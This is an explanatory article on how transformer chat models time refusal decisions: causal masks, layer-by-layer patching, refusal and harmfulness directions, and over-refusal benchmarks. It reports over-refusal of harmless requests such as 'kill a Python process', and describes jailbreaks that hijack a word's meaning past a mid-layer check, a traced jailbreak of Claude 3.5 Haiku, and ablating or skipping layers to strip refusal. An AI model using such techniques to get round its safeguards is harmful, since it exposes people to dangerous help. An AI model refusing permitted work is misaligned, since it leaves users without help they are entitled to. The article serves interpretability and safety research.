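# Whether transformers make safety-relevant decisions before processing the context that should inform them

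## How a transformer reads a prompt, and what deciding too early would mean

Developers train large language models that serve as chat assistants to refuse help with crimes or weapons and to answer almost everything else. Whether a model should refuse often depends on context, such as a caveat at the end of the request, the developer's own instructions, or a fictional frame around an alarming sentence. Models err in both directions. Some prompts, known as jailbreaks, get a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. In the opposite error, over-refusal, a model refuses a harmless request, often because of one alarming word. *XSTest* (Röttger et al., 2023), a set of test prompts for over-refusal, includes the question of how to "kill a Python process", which to a programmer means stopping a program. Röttger and colleagues interpret refusals in the set as evidence of lexical overfitting,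 an excessive reaction to particular words.

One proposed explanation for both errors is that the model settles on refusing or complying before it processes the context it should have weighed. Testing this requires knowing the order in which a transformer, the kind of neural network behind nearly all current language models, does its computation, and what "before" can mean within that computation.

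### Tokens, layers and the causal mask

Software first cuts a prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which updates every token's vector. A token's vector after a given layer is called its hidden state at that layer. Meta's Llama 3 8B, which much of this research uses because its weights are public, has 32 layers and 4,096 numbers in each hidden state.

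A layer works in two steps. Attention takes information from the hidden states of other tokens and mixes it into the state at hand. A small network called the MLP (multilayer perceptron) then transforms each state by itself. Write h(t, l) for the hidden state of token t after layer l. Apart from the numbering of the layers, the update is the one that Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, set out:

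a(t, l) = h(t, l−1) + Attn( h(1, l−1), …, h(t, l−1) )

h(t, l) = a(t, l) + MLP( a(t, l) )

Both steps add to the old state. Whatever a layer writes therefore stays there unless a later layer writes something that cancels it.

The list inside the attention term stops at t. This cut-off, called the causal mask, lets a token draw only on itself and earlier tokens. The mask suits the way these models generate text, one token at a time, when nothing after the current token exists yet. But it also applies to the prompt, which is all there from the start. Katz, Ringel and colleagues (2024), in *Segment-Based Attention Masking for GPTs*, treated this as an avoidable limitation. They fine-tuned seven models twice, once with the ordinary mask and once with a mask that let tokens in the same segment of the prompt draw on each other in both directions. The looser mask raised all seven models' average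 scores on eight commonsense reasoning tests, by 0.8 to 6 points, but they did not measure its effect on refusals.

The two equations mean that the hidden state of token t after layer l depends only on the hidden states of tokens 1 to t after layer l−1. Because this holds at every layer, a hidden state depends only on the tokens up to its own position. The prompts "how do I kill a process" and "how do I kill a rival" therefore produce the same hidden states at the word "kill" in all 32 layers. More layers would not help at that position, because the word that distinguishes the two requests comes later.

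The rule also restricts depth. In *Full-bandwidth Transformer*, Wang, Cai and colleagues (2026) define the earlier states available to token t at layer l as those at positions t′ < t and layers l′ < l. The shallow layers of a new token can therefore use only partly processed states of earlier tokens. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) had already pointed out in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory* that this is odd during generation, when the deeper states of all the earlier tokens exist but the next token's shallow layers cannot access them.

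### Two ways for context to come late

In the request "how do I kill a process on Linux", the clarifying phrase is "on Linux" (Linux is an operating system). The grid below has one column for "how do I", one for each remaining token, and a last one for a fixed marker that opens the model's reply. Each cell shows the part of the clarifying phrase that the hidden state can draw on.

| | how do I | kill | a | process | on | Linux | reply marker |
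|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After layers 2 to 32 | none | none | none | none | "on" | all | all |
| After layer 1 | none | none | none | none | "on" | all | all |
| Before layer 1 | none | none | none | none | "on" | "Linux" | none |

The columns up to "process" come before the phrase, so no layer can give them information from it. The reply marker comes after the phrase and receives that information at the first layer. The marker's column matters most, because the model computes its first reply token from the marker's state after layer 32. Mishra, Chatterjee and Maniyar (2026) state in *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Model's Own Behaviour* that a representation of the whole request can exist only from the request's last token onward, and that the first reply token comes from the last layer at the last position of the prompt.

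A refusal that opens with "I'm sorry" is therefore always computed with access to every word of the prompt, so the claim that "the model refused before it read the context" is literally false. A weaker claim could still be true. The states at "kill" or "process" might encode a classification of the request as harmful, formed without the phrase, and the last column might copy that classification instead of computing a new one.

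Context can also be late in depth, when the words are available to the network but it needs many layers to work out what they imply. Suppose that at the reply marker the sense of "kill" as "stop a program" settles only at layer 20 of 32, while a harm check that pushes towards refusal sits in layer 12. Layer 12 works from the states after layer 11, which contain "on" and "Linux" as words but not the conclusion that follows from them, so the check responds to "kill" and pushes towards refusal. Layers 21 to 32 can use the conclusion and may write a correction, since twelve layers leave plenty of room for one. But they can't return the conclusion to layer 12 so that the check can run again. *Write Back the Δ* (2026) states that "later interpretations cannot directly revise earlier states". If training put the harm check in layer 12 and put no correction above it, the refusal stands, although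 every state above layer 20 contains the right reading of the request.

These layer numbers are invented, but Arditi and colleagues did take their refusal direction for Llama 3 8B from layer 12. This direction is a vector that reduces refusal when removed and produces it when added. They chose it because interventions with it worked best, which doesn't show that refusal happens at that layer. Across their thirteen models, the chosen layer ranged from about a quarter to about three quarters of the way through the model.

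The best evidence on whether this kind of loss occurs in practice comes from factual questions. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman and colleagues, 2024) studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must first identify John Lennon and then his wife. The researchers collected cases in which a model answered correctly about each fact separately but failed on the combination. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate name became decodable at layer 8.9 on average when the model answered correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it failed. The researchers then took a hidden state from a later layer, inserted it at an earlier layer in the same position, and resumed the computation from there. This repaired between 32% and 66% of the failures, depending on the model and the position. These figures are generous, because a case counted as repaired if any one of the many pairs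 of layers gave the right answer. Still, in the repaired cases, the network had computed the needed information, but only after the layers that could have used it.

However, *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026), a later paper, reports that at the last token the final answer can often be decoded at an earlier layer than the intermediate name it supposedly depends on. So saying "the meaning settles at layer 20" is a simplification, and a real model may have no such layer.

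When key information comes late in a prompt, the model can also need more layers to use it. *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning* (2025) considers questions of the form "Who is the boss of the teacher of … of Anna?", with the name at the end. Because of the causal mask, the states at "boss" and "teacher" contain nothing about Anna, so the model has to work through the whole chain at the last few tokens, moving up through the layers. The paper proves, assuming that attention patterns do not depend on the name, that some sets of relations require at least k/(8pdH) layers for k steps, where p is the number of bits per number, d the width of a hidden state and H the number of attention heads per layer. For a model the size of Llama 3 8B at 16-bit precision, the denominator is close to 17 million, so the bound is too weak to rule out any realistic question. It still indicates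 the direction of the effect, which is that when the decisive word comes last, the layers have to do work that earlier positions could otherwise have shared.

Information from the upper layers can return to the bottom of the stack only through the tokens the model writes, each of which becomes new input for all the layers to process. *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision* (Tirosh, Amos and Geva, 2026) puts the capacity of this route at only about 17 bits per token for a vocabulary of 100,000, whereas a hidden state consists of thousands of numbers. A model that writes out its reasoning uses the route hundreds of times before answering, but a model that replies at once computes its first token without having used it.

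### The chat template and the two read positions

Before a request reaches a chat model, a chat template wraps it in fixed tokens that mark who is speaking. The layout below follows the documentation for Meta's *Llama 3.1*, with the special tokens described in words.

| Part of the prompt | What its hidden states can draw on |
|---|---|
| Start marker and a header naming the system role | Only these fixed tokens |
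| System prompt (the developer's instructions), then an end-of-turn marker | The system prompt so far |
| Header naming the user role | The whole system prompt |
| The user's request. Its last token is the end-of-instruction position | The system prompt and the request so far; at the last token, the whole request |
| End-of-turn marker, a header naming the assistant role, a blank line. The last token is the end-of-prompt position | Everything |

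Because the system prompt comes before the request, every token of the request can draw on the developer's instructions, but the states of the instructions are the same whatever the user types. Providers take advantage of this. As Katz and colleagues note, a service can process a long system prompt once and store the result for all its users. For the same reason, Leong, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Safeguarded Ships Run Aground?*, excluded the template tokens before the request from their analysis and studied only those after it.

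Most of the experiments on refusal take measurements at the end-of-instruction or end-of-prompt position. Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, chose these positions after noticing that a model refuses far fewer harmful requests when the template tokens after the request are missing. Those tokens are the same for every prompt and add no facts. Both positions can draw on the complete request, so a difference between them must come from how the network processes the text rather than from missing text.

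Two studies can both report a result "at the end of the prompt" and mean different token positions. In Llama 3 8B, five tokens follow the request, and Arditi and colleagues took their refusal direction from the first, the end-of-turn marker. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) places the decision in most of its models at the token just before the assistant header.

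### The research tools

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict something from a model's hidden states, such as whether a request is harmful. They collect labelled prompts, record the hidden state at one layer and one position for each prompt, and fit a weighted sum of the numbers in that state to predict the label. If the probe does well on new prompts, the state contains the information in an easily extracted form, though the model may not use it.

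Researchers often score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose a probe gives three refused prompts scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two answered prompts scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The refused prompt scores higher in five of the six pairs of one refused and one answered prompt, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing gives 0.5. AUROC measures only the ranking, so it doesn't determine where to set the threshold for an alarm or how many false alarms would follow.

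Patching tests whether a hidden state causally affects the model's output. The researcher runs the model on two prompts and copies a hidden state from one run into the other. Leong and colleagues define the effect as m(clean run with the state replaced) − m(clean run), where m is a measure of behaviour, such as the probability that the model complies. They paired each harmful request with a harmless one of the same length in tokens so that their positions lined up. A related method, attention knockout, blocks the link between two tokens over a range of layers. Biran and colleagues used it, seven layers at a time, to find the layers at which information about the first fact travelled to the end of the prompt.

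Steering adds a chosen vector to the hidden states to push the model's behaviour one way. This vector is often a difference in means, the average state over harmful prompts minus the average over harmless ones. Ablation instead removes a state's component along the vector. For a unit vector r, it replaces the state x with x − r(r·x), where r·x measures how far x points along r. Zhao and colleagues used steering to distinguish the refusal direction from a harmfulness direction, a vector that tracks whether the model treats a request as harmful.

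The logit lens reads a hidden state as a word prediction. A transformer ends with a matrix that turns the last hidden state into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the lens applies that matrix to hidden states from middle layers. *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* (2026) uses the same matrix to measure how strongly each attention or MLP step pushes towards refusal words. It finds that the MLPs' push is more concentrated in late layers after post-training, the phase that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant. When the lens doesn't show a piece of information, that is only weak evidence that the hidden state lacks it. Biran and colleagues used another method, which has the model describe a hidden state in words, to decode the intermediate name from early layers where the lens did not yet show it among its top predictions.

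### Four claims that need different evidence

Papers on the timing of refusal often use similar language for claims of different strength. The weakest claim is that a signal is readable, for example that a probe at the word "process" can predict with an AUROC of 0.9 whether the model will refuse. The network may have begun to decide at that word, but the probe might just as well have picked up the topic of the request, from which anyone could guess the outcome.

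Patching or steering can support the stronger claim that a state has a causal effect. If researchers swap the state at "process" and the refusal disappears, that state contributes to the refusal, though it may be one of many contributors. The result does not imply that the decision was final at that point, since the later phrase "on Linux" could still change it.

The commitment point is the layer or token after which changing the relevant context no longer changes the outcome. Researchers usually look for it by patching one layer after another until the patches stop working. Suppose that swapping the state at "Linux" has no effect from layer 15 upwards. The model may have decided without using the phrase. Or the reply marker may have taken up the phrase at layer 14, so that the model has used the context fully and the original column no longer affects the outcome. To tell these apart, researchers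 must also patch the phrase at lower layers, or change the words themselves, and check whether the outcome ever changes. Commitment at the first reply token need not be final. Among the four models that Reblitz-Richardson compared, the reasoning that GPT-OSS-20B wrote before its answer could turn a refusal into compliance, or the reverse.

A model ignores relevant context when a phrase in the prompt should change its reply but doesn't. An early decision is one possible cause of this outcome. Alternatively, the model may have the phrase in time but give it too little weight, or it may never have learned to connect that kind of information with refusal. In the strict sense, a model decides too early only if it commits at some layer or token before it has access to context that would otherwise have changed its reply.

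Reblitz-Richardson's main experiment shows how a model can leave context unused even when it is available in time. In OLMo-3, an open model from the research institute Ai2, he identified a small set of directions that carry moral content and patched more and more of them between the requests in 42 matched pairs. The model's moral judgments kept shifting as the patch widened, but its refusals stopped changing once the patch covered a single direction for harm. Refusal did not depend on the remaining moral content, even though it was present in the same states. He ran the full test only on OLMo-3. In a smaller comparison, Llama 3.1 8B's refusals did draw on the broader moral content.

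## The view that the harm check runs before the meaning is complete

On this view, real models behave as in the invented example of "kill a process on Linux", where a harm check runs at layer 12 but the meaning doesn't settle until layer 20. A harmful meaning can also emerge after the check, perhaps because a roleplay framing obscured it, and the model then answers a request it should refuse.

The harm check can run before the meaning is complete only if the model settles whether to refuse in its middle layers and, in the cases that go wrong, the decisive meaning appears in later layers.

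### Adding and removing harm, layer by layer

The best evidence for such a commitment point comes from the same study in which Reblitz-Richardson found that OLMo-3's refusals depend on a single direction for harm. He used matched pairs of requests, such as one for help embezzling from an employer and one for help managing the employer's money honestly. Patching the harmful request's content into the harmless one at a single layer adds harm, and patching the other way removes it. He measured how far each patch moved the model's state along the refusal direction at the last token before the reply, so the effects below are shifts in an internal score, not refusal rates.

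Reblitz-Richardson's first attempt on Llama 3.1 8B gave erratic results. The same kind of patch raised the score for some pairs and lowered it for others. In *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026), he attributes these results to the choice of requests. Llama already refused the harmful ones 83% to 100% of the time, so the score was stuck at its ceiling, which can look just like a decision already made. The same patches shifted the model's moral judgments consistently, so the patching itself worked. He then used 36 pairs graded in severity so that Llama refused about half the time.

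With these pairs, adding harm at layer 16 of 32 raised the score by 0.142 (95% interval 0.086 to 0.212), and 81% of the pairs moved the expected way. Removing harm at the same layer changed it by only −0.014, with the pairs split almost evenly between up and down. Lower in the network, removal did work:

| Layer patched in Llama 3.1 8B | Effect of removing harm | Does the 95% interval exclude zero? |
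|---|---|---|
| 8 | −0.12 | Yes |
| 12 | −0.11 | Yes |
| 14 | −0.20 | Yes |
| 16 | −0.014 | No |

Reblitz-Richardson concludes that Llama commits to a refusal before layer 16. OLMo-3 commits at layer 16 or later, since removing harm there still lowered its score by 0.62. Qwen2.5-7B also responded in both directions at layer 14 of 28. Effect sizes are not comparable between models because each model's hidden states have their own scale. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports a similar drop in a multilingual model, where pushing along the harm direction restored refusal in 93% of cases at layer 8 but in only 29% at layer 14.

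To express the asymmetry between adding and removing harm as one number, Reblitz-Richardson uses

A = (|add| − |remove|) / (|add| + |remove|)

which is 1 when only adding harm has an effect and −1 when only removing it does. For Llama at layer 16 this gives (0.142 − 0.014) / (0.142 + 0.014) = 0.82. At first this looked like a special property of Llama, a latch that lets refusal switch on but not off. At layer 12, however, Llama's value was −0.28, with an interval (−0.47 to 0.03) that includes zero. Reblitz-Richardson therefore withdrew the latch and put the 0.82 down to measuring after the model had committed.

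"Committed" may be too strong a word for what happens at layer 16. If the refusal were settled by then, adding harm should have no effect either, yet it still raises the score. The evidence of harm may instead be stored in several places by layer 16, which would explain both results. Replacing one copy would leave the others intact, so removal would fail, while adding one copy would be enough to raise the score. The effect sizes are also imprecise, since a separate run of the removal test at layer 12 gave −0.57 instead of −0.11. OLMo-3 refuses only about 17% of even the most severe requests of this kind, so the internal score is the only evidence that it commits later.

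These pairs also contain no meaning that arrives late, since the harm is plain from the words. Llama's decision drew on rich information about the request by the time it was made. When Reblitz-Richardson restricted the patch at layer 12 to directions that carry moral content, it reproduced 85% of the full patch's effect on Llama's refusal score, compared with 43% for OLMo-3. Removing Llama's refusal direction also lowered its accuracy on moral questions from 75% to 60%, while removing random directions left it at about 75%. The earlier-deciding of these two models therefore makes more use of information about the request, which would be surprising if its check were hasty.

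### A harmful meaning that appears above layer 12

Testing the second condition requires a request whose meaning changes across the model's layers. Some jailbreaks provide one by using context to give an ordinary word a harmful meaning. *In-Context Representation Hijacking* (Yona, Sarid and colleagues, 2025) tracked such a word through the 32 layers of Llama 3 8B, using Biran and colleagues' method of having the model describe the word's hidden state at each layer. On average, across 29 harmful requests that the model had failed to refuse, the hidden state represented the ordinary word in the early layers and the harmful one in the later layers. It still represented the ordinary word at layer 12, where Arditi and colleagues' refusal direction works best.

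Yona and colleagues compare this to a "time of check, time of use" bug, a security flaw in which a program checks something, such as whether a user may open a file, and acts on the result a moment later. An attacker who swaps the file in between gets past the check even though it worked correctly. In this comparison, layer 12 checks a word while its meaning is harmless, but the meaning has changed by the time the upper layers use the word to produce an answer.

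They also offer a rival explanation that doesn't involve timing. The word's state may hold a mixture of both meanings, with enough of the harmful one to shape the answer but too little to trigger a refusal. Their results for a larger model, Gemma 3 27B, fit this explanation, because the model refused more often as the context established the harmful sense more firmly. A check that always ran before the harmful sense appeared would miss it however strong it became. But a firmer context might make the harmful sense appear at a lower layer, which would lead to more refusals under the timing explanation too.

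The comparison of layers isn't enough to distinguish between the two. It covers only requests that the model failed to refuse, and if the harmful sense emerges just as late in requests that the model refuses, then lateness does not explain the failures. It also compares a meaning found at one token with a refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues took from another, the end-of-turn marker after the request. The harmful sense may form separately at that marker, at a different layer. A more direct test would be to take the word's state from a late layer, insert it below layer 12 and see whether the model now refuses.

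### A topic the model recognised only after writing about it

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., Anthropic, 2025) reports a similar test, although it supplies the missing meaning at an earlier token rather than at a lower layer. The paper traces a jailbreak of Claude 3.5 Haiku in which the model began to comply, named a weapon, gave some information about making it, and refused to continue only when it reached a new sentence. The method breaks the model's computation into features, internal units that each respond to a recognisable concept, and estimates which features contributed to each word of the output.

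The researchers found no sign that the model understood what the request was about before it wrote the weapon's name. Writing the name did not cause a refusal. It activated features for the weapon, but features for making the weapon became active only after the model began restating the request in its own words. The two most plausible refusal-related features on the weapon's name reached only about 30% and 10% of their strength in a direct request.

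Lindsey and colleagues then activated one of the missing "making the weapon" features on the weapon's name, at ten times the strength it reached later in the reply. This activated features for harmful requests and could make the model refuse at once. Features for the weapon in more general contexts were much less effective, raising the probability of refusal from almost zero to at most 6%. So the refusal mechanism could have worked earlier if the model had represented the concept of making the weapon at that point, but representing the weapon alone was not enough.

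The refusal was delayed a second time after the model had restated the request. The probability of a refusal at that point was only about 5%, because the model had begun a sentence and tended to finish it grammatically. At the start of the next sentence, features that mark a new sentence combined with those for harmful requests to produce "However" and then the refusal. When the researchers suppressed the new-sentence features but held the attention patterns fixed, the model mostly refused without the "However". When they suppressed the same features and let the attention patterns change, it kept complying. The sentence break therefore acts partly through attention, and the method does not trace what causes attention patterns to form.

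This is better causal evidence than a comparison of layers, but it comes from one prompt and one model that is about two years old. It also contradicts part of the view, because the model detected the harmful request a little later, once the words it had written had passed through the layers, including any that check for harm.

### The parallel from two-step questions

The closest test of whether meaning can arrive too late within a single token's computation comes from factual questions, such as the one about the spouse of the performer of "Imagine". Biran and colleagues corrected many wrong answers by back-patching, which means inserting a hidden state from a late layer into an earlier one. They also used attention knockout and other methods to find when information about the first fact moves to the end of the prompt.

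In Llama 3 8B's correct answers, the transfer was first detected at about layer 10 on average, just over one layer after the intermediate name became decodable. In the failures, the transfer was first detected at about layer 7.5, more than four layers before the name became decodable. The early-check view depends on this pattern, in which one part of the network reads a result before another part has produced it.

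The averages for Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 70B show the same reversal, but those for Llama 2 13B and two Pythia models do not. The results for correct and wrong answers are also not quite comparable. For correct answers, a link counted as important only if blocking it made the model lose the answer, whereas for wrong answers any change in the output was enough. This looser standard may pick out earlier layers.

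*Layer-Order Inversion* explains the same repairs without assuming that the model completes any step too late. It examined questions with up to four steps that Llama 3 8B answered correctly. Where both the final answer and the first intermediate name were decodable, the answer appeared at a lower layer in 37% of two-step questions, 46% of three-step questions and 70% of four-step questions. This should not happen if the model has to finish each step before it starts the next. The paper proposes that shallow layers recall many related facts at once, including likely final answers, and that attention in deeper layers selects from these. When the model fails, the shallow layers may have recalled the right answer too weakly, and back-patching would then help by strengthening the recall.

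As with the results from Yona and colleagues, the meaning may arrive too late or be too weak. Back-patching cannot distinguish these explanations, because both predict that inserting a late state at an earlier layer will help. The evidence for the recall explanation is also limited, since it comes from two small models and the paper describes part of its interpretation as a hypothesis. In Llama 3 8B, the stronger model, disturbing the shallow states at the last tokens had much less effect than disturbing those at the subject of the question, so the early guess may contribute little in that model.

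The analogy with refusal is also limited because a harm check may not need an intermediate result if a single alarming word can trigger it. A two-step question does need one, since naming the performer's spouse requires some idea of who the performer is. The analogy therefore fits jailbreaks in which the model must work out a hidden meaning better than it fits over-refusal of a plain request.

### Whether the best layer for steering is where the check runs

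The timing argument for Llama 3 8B also assumes that the harm check happens at layer 12, because interventions on the refusal direction work best there. But steering can work well at a layer even if the check happens earlier. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) measured how well the refusal direction separates harmful from harmless prompts at each layer of Llama 3.2 1B, and how much steering along it changes the model's behaviour. The correlation between the two was 0.945. Subtracting the direction did nothing at the bottom layer and removed refusal at layer 13 of 16. The direction may be clearest several layers after the computation that produced it, so the best layer for steering may only show where the check's result is easy to change.

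Practical considerations also affect the choice of layer. The procedure in *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) avoids layers where steering makes the model produce repetitive nonsense, regardless of their role in refusal. Steering can also fail at layers that clearly separate the classes of input. In the vision-language model examined in *Depth-Dependent Safety Geometry in Vision-Language Models* (2026), layers 18 to 20 of the vision component separated the classes clearly, yet steering there left the refusal rate near its usual 84%. Steering at layers 7 to 10 produced refusal rates from 6% to 96%.

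Other ways of locating refusal give mixed results. *Tripwire* (2026) found most individual safety-related neurons around layers 12 to 16 in Llama 2 and Llama 3.1, and around layers 15 to 21 in Qwen2.5-7B, with almost none in the early layers. For Llama, this agrees with a check in the middle of the network, but it fits poorly with Yona and colleagues' suspicion that refusal works mostly from shallow representations in the early layers. Gemma 2 9B may have no single layer that controls refusal. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of refusal in that model, one of which responds to ablation from layer 9 and the other only from layer 20.

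A result from *HARC* (2026) is more favourable to the view. In Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions are most alike around layer 12 and differ most in layers 20 to 28. If a harmful meaning emerged only in those upper layers, the model might recognise it as harmful without becoming much more likely to refuse. One would expect this pattern if the link between recognising harm and refusing were strongest in the middle layers, but similar directions do not prove that one drives the other.

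Even so, much of the computation that produces a refusal happens late. Across 36 model checkpoints, *Attention Sees, MLP Refuses* found that attention in the early layers contributes most to making harmfulness readable, while MLPs in the late layers write most of the evidence for refusal. The split also appears in recurrent-depth models, which run the same block of layers several times. In the three models of *Running Fewer Loops Removes Refusal Behaviour in Recurrent-Depth Language Models* (2026), a probe could already separate harmful from harmless prompts after one pass, with an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98. The refusal direction took more passes to stabilize, and models that stopped after fewer passes lost refusal behaviour. Changing a later layer can even reverse the outcome. *SafeDepth* (2026) turned refusals into compliance by skipping one layer after harm was already readable.

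None of this rules out a check at layer 12 whose result the upper layers only carry out. But it does mean that the upper layers could use a meaning that arrives late, so anyone defending the view has to explain why they don't. Training may never have led them to do so, because the harm in most requests is already clear by the middle of the network.

For over-refusal, some evidence suggests the reverse order, in which the model distinguishes harmful requests from the ones it wrongly refuses in time, but then loses the distinction. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) plotted hidden states and found that the two kinds of request were distinguishable at certain intermediate layers but overlapped more in later ones. If the early-check view explained these errors, the distinction should have become clearer in the later layers, after the check had run.

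## The view that refusal is decided at the end of the prompt, with the whole context available

On this view, the model processes the whole request first and decides whether to refuse at the few template tokens that follow it. The causal mask lets those tokens attend to the entire request, so a mistaken refusal must come from the information they draw from it or from what the network does with that information afterwards. The model can therefore interpret the request correctly but lose that interpretation before it replies.

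### How Arditi and colleagues found the refusal direction

The view grew out of a search for a single vector behind refusal, not a study of timing. Arditi and colleagues announced the result in a forum post, *Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction*, and published the paper in June 2024. They studied thirteen chat models from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, with 1.8 billion to 72 billion parameters.

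For each model, they recorded hidden states on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests, at every layer and at every template token after the request. Each combination of a token i and a layer l gives one candidate direction, the difference between two averages:

r(i, l) = mean of h(i, l) over harmful requests − mean of h(i, l) over harmless requests

In Llama 3 8B, five tokens and 32 layers give 160 candidate directions. The researchers tested each one on separate validation prompts and kept the one whose removal most reduced refusal of harmful requests. It also had to produce refusals when added to harmless requests and leave the model's predictions on harmless requests almost unchanged when removed. They excluded the top fifth of the layers because a direction so close to the output might simply represent refusal words. During this search, they measured refusal by the odds that the reply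 would open with a typical refusal token, such as the "I" of "I cannot".

In the main tests, removing the chosen direction from every token's state at every layer sharply reduced refusals of 100 new harmful requests in all thirteen models. Adding it at every token, but only at the layer it came from, made the models refuse most of 100 new harmless requests.

This is strong evidence that refusal depends on the direction, but weak evidence about when the model decides. The candidate directions came only from tokens after the request, so the search could not have picked one from a token inside it. The interventions also changed the states at the request's tokens, where the model might already have begun to decide.

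### Eleven kinds of refusal

Arditi and colleagues put all harmful requests in one group. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computes a separate direction for each of eleven kinds of refusal in Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. Some kinds concern safety, such as hate speech and help with crimes, while others concern questions with missing information or tasks that a language model can't perform.

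The directions differ. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between two of them (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was typically 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Yet steering along almost any of them had the same effect on how often the models refused. In Llama, steering along the hate-speech direction made the model refuse every harmful and every harmless request in the test set. Steering along the direction for questions with no determinate answer made it refuse 97% of the harmful requests and 93% of the harmless ones. The wording of the refusals varied more, from moral disapproval to terse statements of confusion.

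Joad and colleagues conclude that all these directions control refusal in the same way. Part of the similarity is a ceiling effect, however, because when a model refuses nearly everything, we can't tell whether one direction separates requests better than another. At lower strengths, the directions for non-safety refusals took effect somewhat more gradually, but with much the same trade-off between wanted and unwanted refusals.

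Removing the directions shows more of a difference. The researchers pooled requests that the models had refused and counted how many refusals disappeared after each removal:

| Direction removed | Qwen 7B | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety | 12.5% | 14.1% | 1.8% |
| Most effective single kind | 73.5% | 39.1% | 14.1% |
| Computed from a mixture of all eleven kinds | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

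The mixed direction presumably works because averaging over many kinds of refusal keeps what they share. To find that shared part, Joad and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into many units of which only a few are active at once. They found a small core of units common to the different kinds of refusal and a long tail of units specific to one topic or style. They also report that removing the safety direction made refusals collapse on safety requests but left refusal rates of roughly 0.3 to 0.5 for the other kinds. This result is hard to reconcile with the table, because it suggests that the safety direction should have a larger effect on the pool than 1.8% to 14.1%.

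Joad and colleagues recount that Wollschläger and colleagues had already questioned the single direction in 2025, when they showed that several independent directions can each control refusal and together form "concept cones". One vector is still enough to push a model towards or away from refusing, as the original work found, but it doesn't describe everything the model computes when it refuses.

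The newer results also make it harder to identify one place where the decision happens. In Llama 3 8B, Joad and colleagues removed directions taken from the same layer and token that Arditi and colleagues chose, but steered at layer 16 with a direction from the second-to-last template token.

### Harmfulness at one token, refusal a few tokens later

A direction computed from harmful and harmless requests could represent either harm or refusal, because models usually refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* distinguishes the two by using the model's mistakes, which are the harmful requests it accepted and the harmless ones it refused. Zhao and colleagues separately averaged the hidden states for refused harmful requests and for accepted harmless ones. They then checked which average each mistake was closer to, at the last token of the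 request and at the last token of the prompt.

| Mistake | Nearer cluster at the end-of-instruction position | Nearer cluster at the end-of-prompt position |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful request that the model accepted | Refused harmful | Accepted harmless |
| Harmless request that the model refused | Accepted harmless | Refused harmful |

At the end of the request, the states therefore group by whether the request is harmful, and at the end of the prompt, by what the model is about to do. When the model refused a harmless request, its state at the end of the request was nearer the harmless cluster than the harmful one, and the mistake appeared only at the template tokens. If an early check on alarming words such as "kill" had caused the refusal, that state should have fallen in the harmful cluster.

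The clusters describe tendencies, and a state can lie closer to one average for reasons other than harm, such as topic. A later study tests the two positions on 15 models to see how widely the pattern holds. In Llama 2, the harmfulness and refusal directions have a cosine similarity of only about 0.1, but *HARC* found that in Llama 3.1 8B they separate cleanly only in the upper layers. The division between judging harm and deciding to refuse is therefore clearest well above the layers where interventions on refusal tend to work best.

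Refusals drop when the template tokens after the request are missing, which suggests that refusal often forms at those tokens. However, the missing tokens include the marker that opens the assistant's reply, and without it the model may stop behaving as an assistant and might simply continue the user's request, as a raw text predictor would. Developers have reason to care about the drop whatever its cause. *DeShortcut-Align* (2026) uses the gap in robustness with and without the template to measure how well its safety training works in a reasoning model.

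### The reply-inversion test and what counts as refusing

To test for a causal effect, Zhao and colleagues computed the harmfulness direction as the difference between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, measured at the end of the request. Adding this direction to harmless requests made Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen 2 refuse them. Adding the refusal direction had the same effect, so this test did not establish whether the two directions represent different things.

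The researchers therefore devised a task in which recognising harm and saying no lead to different words. They described what a user wanted, asked whether the request could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. The two directions then had different effects, as the conference slides for *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* set out:

| Request | No steering | Harmfulness direction | Refusal direction added |
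|---|---|---|---|
| Making a cake | "No" | Added: "Certainly" | "No" |
| A plainly harmful request | "Certainly" | Subtracted: "No" | "No" |

Steering along the harmfulness direction changes the model's answer about harm. Steering along the refusal direction produces "No" in both rows, even where "No" means that a harmful request is harmless.

A reader of the paper's online summary objected to the word "refusal" here. In the earlier steering experiment, a refusal was a reply containing phrases such as "Sorry", but in the inversion task, the "refusal rate" was the share of "No" answers. Answering "No" to a question is not refusing to answer it. The reader argued that if the refusal direction only produced a "No", the result might count against the claim that the direction controls refusal. Another commenter pointed out that the summary had mixed up which answer the model should give for a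 harmful request.

The authors confirmed that the rate referred to "No" answers in this task. They described "refusal direction" as mainly a functional name for a vector that makes the model produce refusal words. They said its meaning depends on context and called its effect "more shallow" than a true refusal. They said that without the instruction to choose between the two words, a steered model may ignore the question and decline to help, or answer with something like "No".

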